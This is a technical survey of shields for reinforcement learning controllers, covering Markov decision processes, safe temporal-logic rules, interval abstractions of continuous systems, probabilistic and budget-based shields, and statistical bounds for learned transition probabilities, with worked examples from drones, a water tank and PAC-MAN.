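# Verifying and shielding neural network controllers with finite-state models: what changes when the system is continuous and unknown

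## Shields, Markov decision processes and finite abstractions

A controller is the rule by which a machine picks its next action, such as how far to turn the rudder or when to brake. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds this rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network. A shield is a separate component between the controller and the machine that blocks or replaces any action too likely to violate a stated safety requirement. Engineers compute the shield from a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, usually one with finitely many states and known probabilities. In many physical systems, however, positions and speeds vary continuously, and nobody has written down exactly how they change.

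### Testing, verifying and shielding

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during or after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of the problem to exploration, since the learner has to try actions to find out what they do, and some are harmful. Designers can penalize unsafe actions in the reward, but this does not rule them out. The trained network can also act unsafely. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe deep reinforcement learning as still prone to occasional catastrophic failures without additional safeguards.

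Testing often misses rare failures. If a network crashes a drone on one flight in a thousand, 1,000 independent test flights will include no crashes about 37% of the time. After 1,000 flights without a crash, testers can be 95% confident only that the crash rate is below roughly 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million flights without a crash. They have to start again each time the network is retrained, and the results apply only to flights with starting conditions like those they chose.

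Formal methods, which prove properties of systems mathematically, can replace the test flights with a calculation on a model. One way is to verify a fixed network by bounding the probability that the network and the model together break the rule. The bound does not apply to the next version of the network. The other way is to build a shield, which works out in advance which actions are acceptable in each situation and enforces this on any network. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) calls shielding policy-agnostic for this reason, and contrasts it with policy synthesis, where an algorithm constructs one safe controller. A shield's designers don't have to reason about what the network computes, as a verifier does, but they must judge every action in every state, including many that no sensible network would choose.

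### Markov decision processes and safety rules

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states with a start state, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the controller takes action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone on a city grid. Flying north from cell 4A normally takes the drone to cell 4B, but with some fixed probability a southwest wind pushes it diagonally into 5B, where there is a building.

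A policy is the formal counterpart of the controller. It maps the history so far to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. A network that reads only the current state is a memoryless policy. Fixing the policy removes the choices from the MDP and leaves only chance, which makes it a Markov chain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that evaluating a policy then amounts to model checking this chain, which means computing the probability that a given property holds.

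Safety rules need a precise language too. Each state carries labels such as "wet", "charger" or "obstacle", so a run of the system produces a sequence of label sets, called a trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements about traces. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, work with the part of it called safe LTL, whose formulas combine labels and negated labels with "and", "or", ○ ("at the next step") and □ ("at every step from now on"). "Never hit an obstacle" is □¬obstacle. A rule with some memory in it is

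□(¬wet ∨ ○¬charger)

which forbids a robot to be at the charger one step after it was wet.

Such rules are easy to monitor because they describe safety languages. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (1999) define a safety language as one in which every violating sequence has a finite bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation can repair. In their example, a sequence must be all zeros or all ones, so the first 01 or 10 violates the rule. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" has no bad prefix, because the drone could still arrive later. Safe LTL leaves out the "eventually" operator.

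Because violations show up in finite time, a deterministic finite automaton, called the violation automaton, can recognise them. It has a start state, transitions determined by the labels it reads, and one or more final states that mean "the rule is now broken". The robot's rule needs three states. The automaton starts in *calm* and moves to *alert* when it reads "wet". From *alert*, it moves permanently to *broken* if the next label set contains "charger". Otherwise, it stays in *alert* if the robot is still wet and returns to *calm* if not.

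The last step is to combine the MDP and the automaton into a product model, in which each state is a pair of one MDP state and one automaton state. The MDP part moves with its original probabilities, and the labels determine how the automaton part moves. With 1,000 MDP states and three automaton states, there are at most 3,000 pairs. Breaking the rule now means reaching a pair whose automaton state is *broken*, so a question about whole histories becomes a question about reaching bad states. A policy therefore needs no memory beyond the current pair.

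### The probability of reaching a bad state

Value iteration answers that question by working backwards. Write V(s) for the probability of reaching a bad state from s. Start with V₀(s) = 1 for bad states and 0 for all others. Bad states keep the value 1, and every other state gets the update

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₖ(s′)

where the sum runs over all successors s′. After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the probability of hitting a bad state within k steps if every choice along the way is as dangerous as possible. With a minimum in place of the maximum, the same recursion gives the risk under the most careful policy. For one fixed policy, put in the actions that the policy takes.

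A toy model from Könighofer and colleagues shows how far apart these numbers can be. A system passes through four states in a row. In each state, action A moves it on safely, while action B moves it on with probability 0.9 and sends it to a bad state with probability 0.1. The maximum probability of reaching the bad state is 0.1 from the last of the four states, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 from the one before it, 0.271 from the second and 0.3439 from the first. The minimum is 0 from all four, because a policy that always takes A never reaches the bad state.

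If every step carries at least some fixed risk, however small, failure becomes certain in the long run, so many probabilistic guarantees cover a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission. Reed and Lahijanian want guarantees without a time limit, so they have to assume that the random disturbances never exceed a fixed size. When there is no time limit, the values Vₖ increase towards the true risk, so a computation that stops early underestimates it. Suilen and colleagues list variants of the computation, including interval iteration, that address such accuracy problems.

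### Pre-shields and post-shields

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, turn these values into a shield as follows. The risk of taking action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where V is the minimum version, so the risk is the chance of disaster if the controller takes a now and behaves as carefully as possible ever after. The designer picks a limit δ for this number. A pre-shield acts before the controller chooses and offers it the set of actions whose risk is at most δ. A post-shield acts afterwards: it passes a chosen action through if the risk is at most δ and otherwise substitutes another, perhaps braking, perhaps the safe action that the network itself ranked highest. In some states no action meets the limit. Their pre-shield then falls back on the least risky actions available.

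Both positions go back at least to Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The choice between them is mostly an engineering decision. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but it can slow exploration, and it can disrupt learning if the algorithm credits a reward to the action the network chose instead of the one the machine carried out. The choice makes little difference to what the shield permits. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both types from the same strategy, which keeps every permissible action, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert each type into the other.

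The limit δ applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. In the four-state toy model, action B has risk 0.1 in every state, because the risk is calculated as if the controller played safe afterwards. A shield with δ = 0.1 therefore always allows B, but a controller that always takes B ends in a bad state with probability 0.34. Könighofer and colleagues accept this in exchange for a simple shield. Bounding the risk of the whole run requires either computing it for the most dangerous policy the shield allows or keeping track of the risk already taken.

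That makes shields stricter, which is a drawback of its own. A shield's permissiveness is the extent to which it leaves safe policies untouched, and a shield that permits only standing still is safe but useless. For rules that must never be broken, one shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible. Heck and colleagues prove that if some probability of violation is acceptable, no shield for MDPs in general can be both.

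### Finite abstractions and interval MDPs

Value iteration needs a list of states that fits in a computer's memory. A drone's position, speed and battery charge take values on a continuum, and no such list exists. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, a paper on a software tool of that name, write such a system as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, ηₖ)

where x is the state, u the control input, η random noise and f the dynamics, the function that turns the present into the next moment. To get a finite model they cut a bounded part of the state space into boxes, called cells, and let each cell be one state of the model. One extra state stands for everything outside. The cuts follow the borders of the labelled regions, so that no cell is half obstacle and half free space. The result is a finite abstraction. To use it at run time, the shield or controller looks up which cell contains the current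 x.

A cell has no single transition probability, because the probability depends on where in the cell the system starts. For example, suppose a system on a line moves by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and one cell runs from 0 to 1. From the middle of the cell, the system certainly stays inside. From either edge, it leaves with probability 0.5. The abstraction should therefore give the probability of staying as the interval [0.5, 1], and the probability of moving to each neighbouring cell as [0, 0.5].

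A model with such entries is an interval MDP. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an MDP in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability bound. For each state and action, the lower bounds must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution satisfies the bounds. Interval MDPs are one kind of robust MDP, a model that gives each state and action a set of possible next-state distributions, where the set can have any shape.

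To draw a safe conclusion from a set of possibilities, the analysis assumes the worst one. By convention, an adversary, which many papers call nature, makes this worst-case choice. The controller picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the intervals allow, and chance picks the next state. The adversary may choose differently each time the system returns to the same cell. This suits an abstraction because the real system will seldom return to the same point of the cell. Suilen and colleagues report that, for reward objectives over an unlimited horizon, the adversary gains nothing from changing its choice. For these objectives, the assumption therefore need not be too pessimistic even when the system really has finitely many states and fixed but unknown probabilities.

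Using intervals loses some precision. In the example on the line, the adversary may choose probability 0.5 for staying and 0.25 for moving to each neighbour, even though the system can leave on only one side from any given point in the cell. The worst case in the interval MDP is at least as bad as the worst case in the real system, and often worse. This error is conservative, so a proof of safety for the interval MDP still holds for the real system. Smaller cells reduce the error, but more of them are needed.

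Zero lower bounds also need care because they let the adversary delete a transition, which some standard methods do not allow. Suilen and colleagues exclude them from their definition. Bahmani and colleagues allow them, call the resulting models unstable, and show that general LTL rules then require stronger automata than they do for ordinary MDPs. A deterministic automaton, such as the violation automaton of a safe LTL rule, is strong enough in either case.

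Value iteration still works if each update replaces the known distribution with the one the adversary would choose, which can be found by sorting the successors by risk. Suppose an action can lead to three successors whose current risk values are 1, 0.2 and 0, with probability intervals [0.05, 0.2], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6]. Each successor first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.65 of the probability and leaves 0.35. The adversary gives as much of this as it can to the most dangerous successor, using 0.15 to raise it from 0.05 to its upper bound of 0.2. The remaining 0.20 goes to the next most dangerous, which rises from 0.3 to 0.5, still below its upper bound. The harmless successor stays at 0.3.

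| Successor's risk value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.05, 0.2] | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **Risk of the action** | | **0.30** | **0.12** |

The worst-case risk is 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.30. Assigning the spare 0.35 of probability in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.12. Multiplying every value by its upper probability bound and adding the results would give 0.32, which is too high because the upper bounds add up to 1.4 and no distribution can reach them all. Suilen and colleagues' algorithm assigns spare probability to successors in ascending order of value, since a high value in their setting is a reward that the adversary tries to minimize. The order reverses when the value is a risk.

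If the limit on an action's risk is 0.2, the true risk here could be above or below it, so a shield that must be safe blocks the action. Wide intervals therefore make the shield less permissive, even where the real system is safe.

### Violation threshold and confidence level

When the intervals come from data, a guarantee contains two probabilities, and they concern different things.

The violation threshold p limits the probability that a run of the system breaks the rule. Reed and Lahijanian ask for a shield that allows only policies with a violation probability below p, and they set p to 0.05 in their experiments. The randomness comes from the wind on the day of the flight.

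The confidence level concerns the data. The intervals are estimated from a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can produce an interval that misses the true probability. Badings and colleagues include this risk in their problem statement, which is to compute, from a random dataset, a policy and a number λ such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the dataset, the policy satisfies its specification with probability at least λ. Here 1 − β is the confidence level. The probability that λ bounds is over runs, so 1 − λ corresponds to the violation threshold.

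If a hundred teams each collect their own data and compute their own shield, with p = 0.05 and a confidence level of 0.99, then on average at least 99 of them get a valid model. For each of those teams, at most 5% of runs violate the rule. A team with an invalid model has no such bound and may have no way of noticing. Averaged over teams and flights, the chance of a violation is at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, but this average doesn't show how failures cluster. An invalid model affects every flight that relies on it, while bad weather affects one flight at a time.

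A high confidence level is also harder to reach than it looks, because all the intervals must be correct at once. An abstraction with 10,000 cells, five actions per cell and 20 possible successors per action contains a million intervals. Badings and colleagues divide β equally among them, so with an overall β of 0.01, each interval may have at most a one in a hundred million chance of being wrong. They nonetheless regard confidence very close to 1 as attainable, and later results in this field usually report confidence levels in that range. The threshold p, by contrast, is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, so more data cannot determine it.

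### The known model and the finite state space

A shield computed from a fully known model has a violation threshold but needs no confidence level, because it is not estimated from data. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds relative to the model, so the shield cannot protect against a safety-relevant factor that the model leaves out. Reed and Lahijanian note that most earlier shields assume that a finite MDP describes the safety-relevant behaviour and that the designer knows this MDP in advance.

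Recent work on shielding still assumes a known model. Pranger and Könighofer's tool requires the user to write down a finite model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) gives a strict safety guarantee during both training and deployment, provided the safety-relevant dynamics are known.

A shield can be built on a finite-state model even when that model is not known in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the MDP from experience and revises the shield as data arrive. Safety then conflicts with exploration, because the learner has to gather some of its data from actions that the current shield forbids. When the model is known but the states are continuous, abstractions can be computed from the equations, both for shields and for checking a single fixed network. The intervals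 in these abstractions account for the size of the cells, and there is no sampling error because the abstractions are not estimated from data. Bahmani and colleagues describe earlier work on an intermediate case, in which the dynamics are linear and known and only the distribution of the noise is unknown.

Reed and Lahijanian drop both assumptions, and knew of no earlier shield that did so with a guarantee for the real system. They learn the dynamics by Gaussian process regression, which gives an estimate and its uncertainty. Badings and colleagues also drop both, but their tool synthesises its own controller instead of filtering the actions of an existing one. It needs a simulator it can restart from any state and a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the next state can change as the current state changes.

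Some bound of this kind is unavoidable, because a dataset covers only finitely many points, and without a limit on how sharply the dynamics can vary from one state to another, the system could do anything between them. Reed and Lahijanian also assume a bound, in their case on the complexity of the unknown function. So "unknown dynamics" in this literature means unknown except for a smoothness bound that someone has to supply. If that bound is too small, the proof no longer applies to the real system, whatever the confidence level.

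## A shield computed from a known finite model

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning and required that the agent never break the safety rule, during training or afterwards. They compute the shield from two finite automata, one for the rule and one for the environment. The shield uses no probabilities and guards against anything the environment might do, however unlikely.

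### From a safety rule to a shield

The rule automaton works like the violation automaton described above. The environment automaton is a finite abstraction without probabilities that lists the observations that can follow each action. It must include everything the real system can do and may include more. Because it can leave out details irrelevant to safety, it can be finite even when the real system has infinitely many states.

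Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner tries to save energy and has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield needs only the flow limits.

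The next step turns the two automata into a game. Each game state pairs a rule state with an environment state, which gives 602 states for the tank. An environment player picks the next observation, a system player picks the action, and the system player loses if the rule is ever broken. An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the losing states. It marks them as dangerous, then adds every state from which the environment player can force the game into a dangerous state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside the region.

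In the tank, opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add six litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose three litres in three seconds with the valve closed. Both limits are computed by looking ahead rather than written into the rule.

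Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the learner does next. The real system may be a different MDP in which the action is harmless, so a coarse abstraction makes the shield stricter than necessary. A wrong abstraction is worse, because if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the system player and the correctness proof no longer applies to that run.

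They tested the method on the tank and in three other settings. Robots on two small grids had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or another moving robot. On one grid, the robot also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A neural network learned to steer a simulated car around a block. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute.

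The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also learned faster in the grid, car and tank experiments. In Seaquest, the shield did not change the learner's performance. Results also depended on how the shield corrected the learner. On the larger grid, only one learner found the best path. It submitted a ranking of three actions, the shield took the first safe one, and the learner received no penalty for the actions the shield rejected.

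The car comes closest to a continuous system, since its state consists of a position and a heading. Its shield receives only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. The designers chose this finite description, and the safety proof assumes that the abstraction built on it is conservative. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. They consider this unavoidable wherever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

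### Accepting a small risk

The safety game treats a gust of wind that occurs once in a billion flights like one that occurs on every flight. If every available action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. Even when perfect safety is possible, enforcing it can be very restrictive. Heck and colleagues tested an absolute shield on a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, and it allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that pursued its reward without regard to safety.

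Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the absolute requirement with a comparison between actions. A revised version appeared as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). A model checker computes risk(s, a), as defined above, for each action. The shield allows a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s

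Here δ is between 0 and 1, and a higher δ makes the shield stricter, unlike the absolute limit δ in the previous section. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.04, and if it has a risk of 0.3, the limit is 0.6. The safest action always passes, so the controller always has at least one action available. But if the safest action has zero risk, the limit is also zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk, for every δ above 0. This happened throughout Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, so they also tested an additive variant, which compares risks by their difference.

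Jansen and colleagues assume that part of the model is known and learn the rest from observation. In their setting, one controlled agent moves around a map and must avoid other agents, such as the ghosts in the arcade game PAC-MAN or other forklifts in a warehouse. They take the map, every agent's position and the list of collisions as given, and learn how the other agents move. They watch each one on small maps and count how often it takes each path, depending on roughly where the controlled agent is (near or far, north or south). If a ghost at some junction goes left 60 times out of 100 when the player is near and to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.6.

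The model checker then treats 0.6 as exact. Jansen and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, as a way to work out how much data is enough, but their shield has no probability intervals or confidence level. They acknowledge that the learned model is an approximation whose errors accumulate over time, which is one reason they look only ten steps ahead.

The other reason is size. The full PAC-MAN game in one of their mazes has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be eaten or uneaten. Dots don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduces the number to about 10¹². Jansen and colleagues compute the shield separately for each position and each ghost, using many models of about a million states. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. The share of games won during the 300 training episodes changed as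 follows.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Shielding still raised the average score in the largest maze from −129 to 340, because the player survived longer. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%.

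Much of a six-hour computation covers situations that never arise. Online shielding avoids this by analysing actions while the machine is running. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which follows *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), evaluates actions over a finite lookahead instead of computing the shield for every state and action in advance. The analysis has to finish before the next decision is due, and it still cannot detect dangers beyond the lookahead, as in the large mazes.

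Jansen and colleagues' shield, like one with an absolute limit, evaluates each action separately and does not bound the risk of a whole run. They considered assuming the most dangerous continuation instead. That would give a guarantee, but the shield may then restrict the controller too much and can leave it with no permitted action.

### Exact probabilities and unlimited time

If the probabilities are known exactly and the number of states is finite, the ten-step limit is just a convenience. The computation for the safety game always ends, because each round either adds at least one state to the dangerous set or stops. A game with 602 states needs at most 602 rounds, and Könighofer and colleagues note that the total work grows linearly with the size of the game graph. In a continuous state space, the dangerous region could keep growing by smaller and smaller amounts, so the computation might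 never end.

The smallest possible risk V(s) in a finite MDP can also be computed exactly by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with finitely many linear constraints. Le Court and colleagues point out that this is slow in practice and that value iteration is faster. However, ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, and a shield needs an upper bound. Interval iteration computes a lower and an upper bound together and stops once they are close enough.

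An upper bound β covers unlimited time if it has one more property. It must equal 1 in every bad state, and every other state s must have some action a with

Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

Le Court and colleagues call such a bound inductive. A controller that always takes these actions keeps the expected value of β from rising. Since β is 1 in a bad state and never negative, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most the value of β at the start. If β starts at 0.05, the risk is at most 5% however long the machine runs.

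A computer checks this bound by evaluating one inequality per state. A continuous system would have infinitely many inequalities, and in an unknown system nobody could evaluate any of them exactly, because each contains the transition probabilities.

### Why a shield cannot be both safe and maximally permissive

Some difficulties remain even with a perfect finite model. Heck and colleagues use a five-state counterexample to prove that, once some risk is acceptable, no shield can in general be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged.

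From the start state, the only action leads to state L or state R, each with probability 0.5. In both L and R, the controller can take a careful action, which leads to a safe end state, or a reckless action, which always leads to the bad state. With a violation threshold of 0.5, three of the four deterministic policies are safe.

| Choice in L | Choice in R | Probability of the bad state | Safe at threshold 0.5? |
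|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

A safe shield must intervene somewhere when the controller is reckless in both states. Suppose it intervenes in L. Its input is then the history (start, then L) and the proposed action (reckless). A controller that is reckless in L and careful in R produces the same input, so the shield overrides it too, although that controller is safe. If the shield intervenes in R instead, it overrides the controller that is careful in L and reckless in R, which is also safe. A safe shield therefore interferes with at least one safe controller.

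Heck and colleagues adapt the example to every threshold between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0 the problem disappears, because a risky action in L is then unacceptable whatever the controller would do in R.

The difficulty arises because a shield works for any controller and receives only one run at a time. Someone verifying a fixed network could look up what it does in L and in R and add the two risks. A better model would not help the shield, since the model in the example is already perfect. The difficulty also means that Reed and Lahijanian must be using "maximally permissive" in a narrower sense when they describe their algorithm for interval MDPs.

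### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield for a positive threshold has to assume something about the branches that the current run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have been as careful as possible there. It adds up the extra risk that the controller has taken along the current run:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (risk(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ))

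Here hₖ is the history up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the choices made in it, and the bracket is the chosen action's risk minus the smallest possible risk. The shield allows an action as long as the sum, including that action, does not exceed the threshold minus V(start). In the example, V(start) is 0, so the limit is 0.5. Being reckless in L adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which equals the limit and is therefore allowed, and the same holds in R. The optimistic shield therefore never blocks a safe policy, but it also allows the controller that reaches the bad state with certainty.

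The pessimistic shield assumes the controller would have been as dangerous as possible in the other branches. It credits the controller for each choice that is safer than the worst one available, and allows risk only once this credit covers the difference between the maximum risk at the start and the threshold. In the example this difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A controller that proposes to be reckless in L or R has no credit, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield is always safe, but here it permits only the policy that is careful everywhere.

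Heck and colleagues describe a family of shields between these two, which they call saturated. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the example, for any c between 0 and 1, one saturated shield lets the controller be reckless in L with probability up to c and in R with probability up to 1 − c. The total risk is then at most 0.5c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5. Each c gives a different shield, and none allows every policy that another allows, so someone has to decide how to divide the risk between the two branches.

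Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. Instead, they build shields from a log of the controller's past histories and choices. They start with the absolute shield and add each logged choice only if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield allows still meets the threshold. Every shield built this way is safe, and with more data the sequence approaches a saturated one. The order of the log matters, because the first high-risk choice in it can use up all the risk that the threshold permits.

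The same construction works without an existing log if the shield is updated between episodes. Heck and colleagues call this an online shield, although it differs from the lookahead method described earlier. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time it comes up and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating immediately would be unsafe. In the example, the shield would allow the reckless choice in L as soon as a run reached L, and the one in R as soon as a run reached R. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the controller would reach the bad state every time.

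The models in the experiments had between 15 and about 87,000 states. The table gives the results for the reward-seeking agent in two drone delivery tasks with a threshold of 0.2. Each entry shows the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Small task (1,859 states) | Large task (about 87,000 states) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24, 100% | 0.91, 100% |
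| Absolute | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Pessimistic | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.24, 100% | 0.14, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.24, 100% | 0.59, 97% |
| Built from a log | 0.20, 66% | 0.20, 74% |
| Updated between episodes | 0.16, 54% | 0.20, 73% |

The pessimistic shield was as strict as the absolute one, and the optimistic shield missed the threshold in both tasks. The additive δ-shield did very well in the large task but had no effect in the small one, and we cannot predict from its construction which will happen. Among the shields with a guarantee, the two built from behaviour were by far the most permissive, and they were fast enough to use, answering at least 700 queries per second.

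Their weakness is that they need a lot of data, because they grant permissions for specific histories. When an agent in the small drone task chose its actions at random, a log of one million steps left the shield no more permissive than the absolute one, probably because random behaviour rarely repeats a long history. A variant that uses only the current state allowed 81% of that agent's choices at the same threshold, compared with 72%. For the reward-seeking agent in the large task, however, this variant allowed no more than the absolute shield. In a continuous system an exact history would almost never recur, so the method would need a finite abstraction to learn from a log.

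### Letting the controller declare its risk

Le Court and colleagues avoid the guesswork about other branches by making the controller state its plans. Their shield adds a number q to the state, the risk budget, which limits the probability of a violation from now on. At the start, q equals the violation threshold p. At each step the controller chooses an action a and also declares a budget α(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

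Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q

and if every α(s′) is at least β(s′), the inductive upper bound on the smallest risk from s′. Chance then picks the next state, and the budget declared for it becomes the new q. If the controller randomises between actions, the first condition has to hold on average over its choice.

The safety proof resembles the one for β. The expected budget never rises, and a bad state always requires a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching a bad state is at most p. This bound holds without a time limit and during training. Because β is inductive, the controller always has at least one acceptable choice.

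In Heck and colleagues' example, the controller begins with q = 0.5 and must declare budgets for L and R before chance picks one of them. The budgets have to satisfy

0.5 · α(L) + 0.5 · α(R) ≤ 0.5

so they can add up to at most 1. A controller that wants to be reckless in L declares 1 for L and 0 for R. If it reaches L, it may be reckless, and if it reaches R, it has to be careful. The opposite declaration allows recklessness only in R, and 0.5 for each lets the controller be reckless half the time in either state. To be reckless in both, it would have to declare 1 twice, and the shield rejects this because the average is 1.

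Every safe policy in the example now has a declaration that lets it through unchanged, and no declaration leads to more risk than the threshold allows. The impossibility proof still holds because it covers only shields whose sole inputs are the history and the controller's current choice of action. In L, such a shield cannot distinguish two controllers that behave alike there but would behave differently in R. Here the shield can distinguish them because they made different declarations at the start. If the designer fixed the declaration at c for L and 1 − c for R, the result would be the saturated shield described above. Le Court and colleagues instead let the learner choose the declaration, so it can allocate the risk where it brings the most reward.

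The shield no longer works with an arbitrary network, because the network must be trained to take the budget as an extra input and to output budgets along with its actions. Le Court and colleagues expect the larger state and action spaces to slow learning. They also prove that the best policy under the shield approaches the best safe policy of the original MDP as β approaches the true minimum risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

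They tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on tasks with between 81 and more than 100,000 states. The shielded learner stayed within the thresholds, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, throughout training. It also earned clearly more reward than two established algorithms that build a safety constraint into learning. It usually learned only slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO. The exceptions were two tasks in which the shortest route led too close to lava. Unshielded PPO learned that route almost immediately, while the shielded learner needed longer to find a safe way to the goal.

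Both β and the check on the declared budgets depend on the probabilities P(s, a, s′), at least for the safety-relevant part of the system. A robust version of the budget shield does not require their exact values.

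## A finite model whose probabilities are unknown

Designers often know which states and actions a system has, but not the transition probabilities. They can still estimate them by running the system, or a simulator of it, and counting how often each transition occurs. A shield that treats these estimates as exact, as Jansen and colleagues' does, has no guarantee. The usual remedy is to put an interval around each estimate, which gives an interval MDP, and compute the shield for the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

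### From counts to intervals

Suppose the designers have recorded N visits to a state s in which the controller took action a, and k of them ended in s′. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the fraction k/N can be from the true probability. If τ is the error they accept for this one interval, then with probability at least 1 − τ the truth lies within η of k/N, where

η = √( ln(2/τ) / (2N) )

An interval of plus or minus 0.05 with an error probability of one in a million therefore requires ln(2,000,000) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,902 visits. (Omitting the square root from the formula for the interval's width, an easy copying mistake, would give 146.) Halving the width quadruples the number to about 11,600. Making the error probability a thousand times smaller at the original width adds only about 1,400 visits.

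Making an interval much less likely to be wrong takes relatively few extra visits, so designers can require all intervals to hold at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides the total error probability equally among the transitions, as Badings and colleagues do. The probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most that total. With 10,000 transitions and a total of 0.01, each interval is allowed an error probability of one in a million. If every action has four possible successors, those transitions belong to 2,500 state-action pairs, and intervals of plus or minus 0.05 still require about 7.3 million visits in total.

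Hoeffding's interval is equally wide for common and rare outcomes. The width of the Clopper-Pearson interval also depends on k, the number of times the outcome occurred in N visits. The interval's upper end is the largest probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of at least τ/2, and its lower end is the smallest probability at which k or more would. For an outcome that never occurred, the upper end is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

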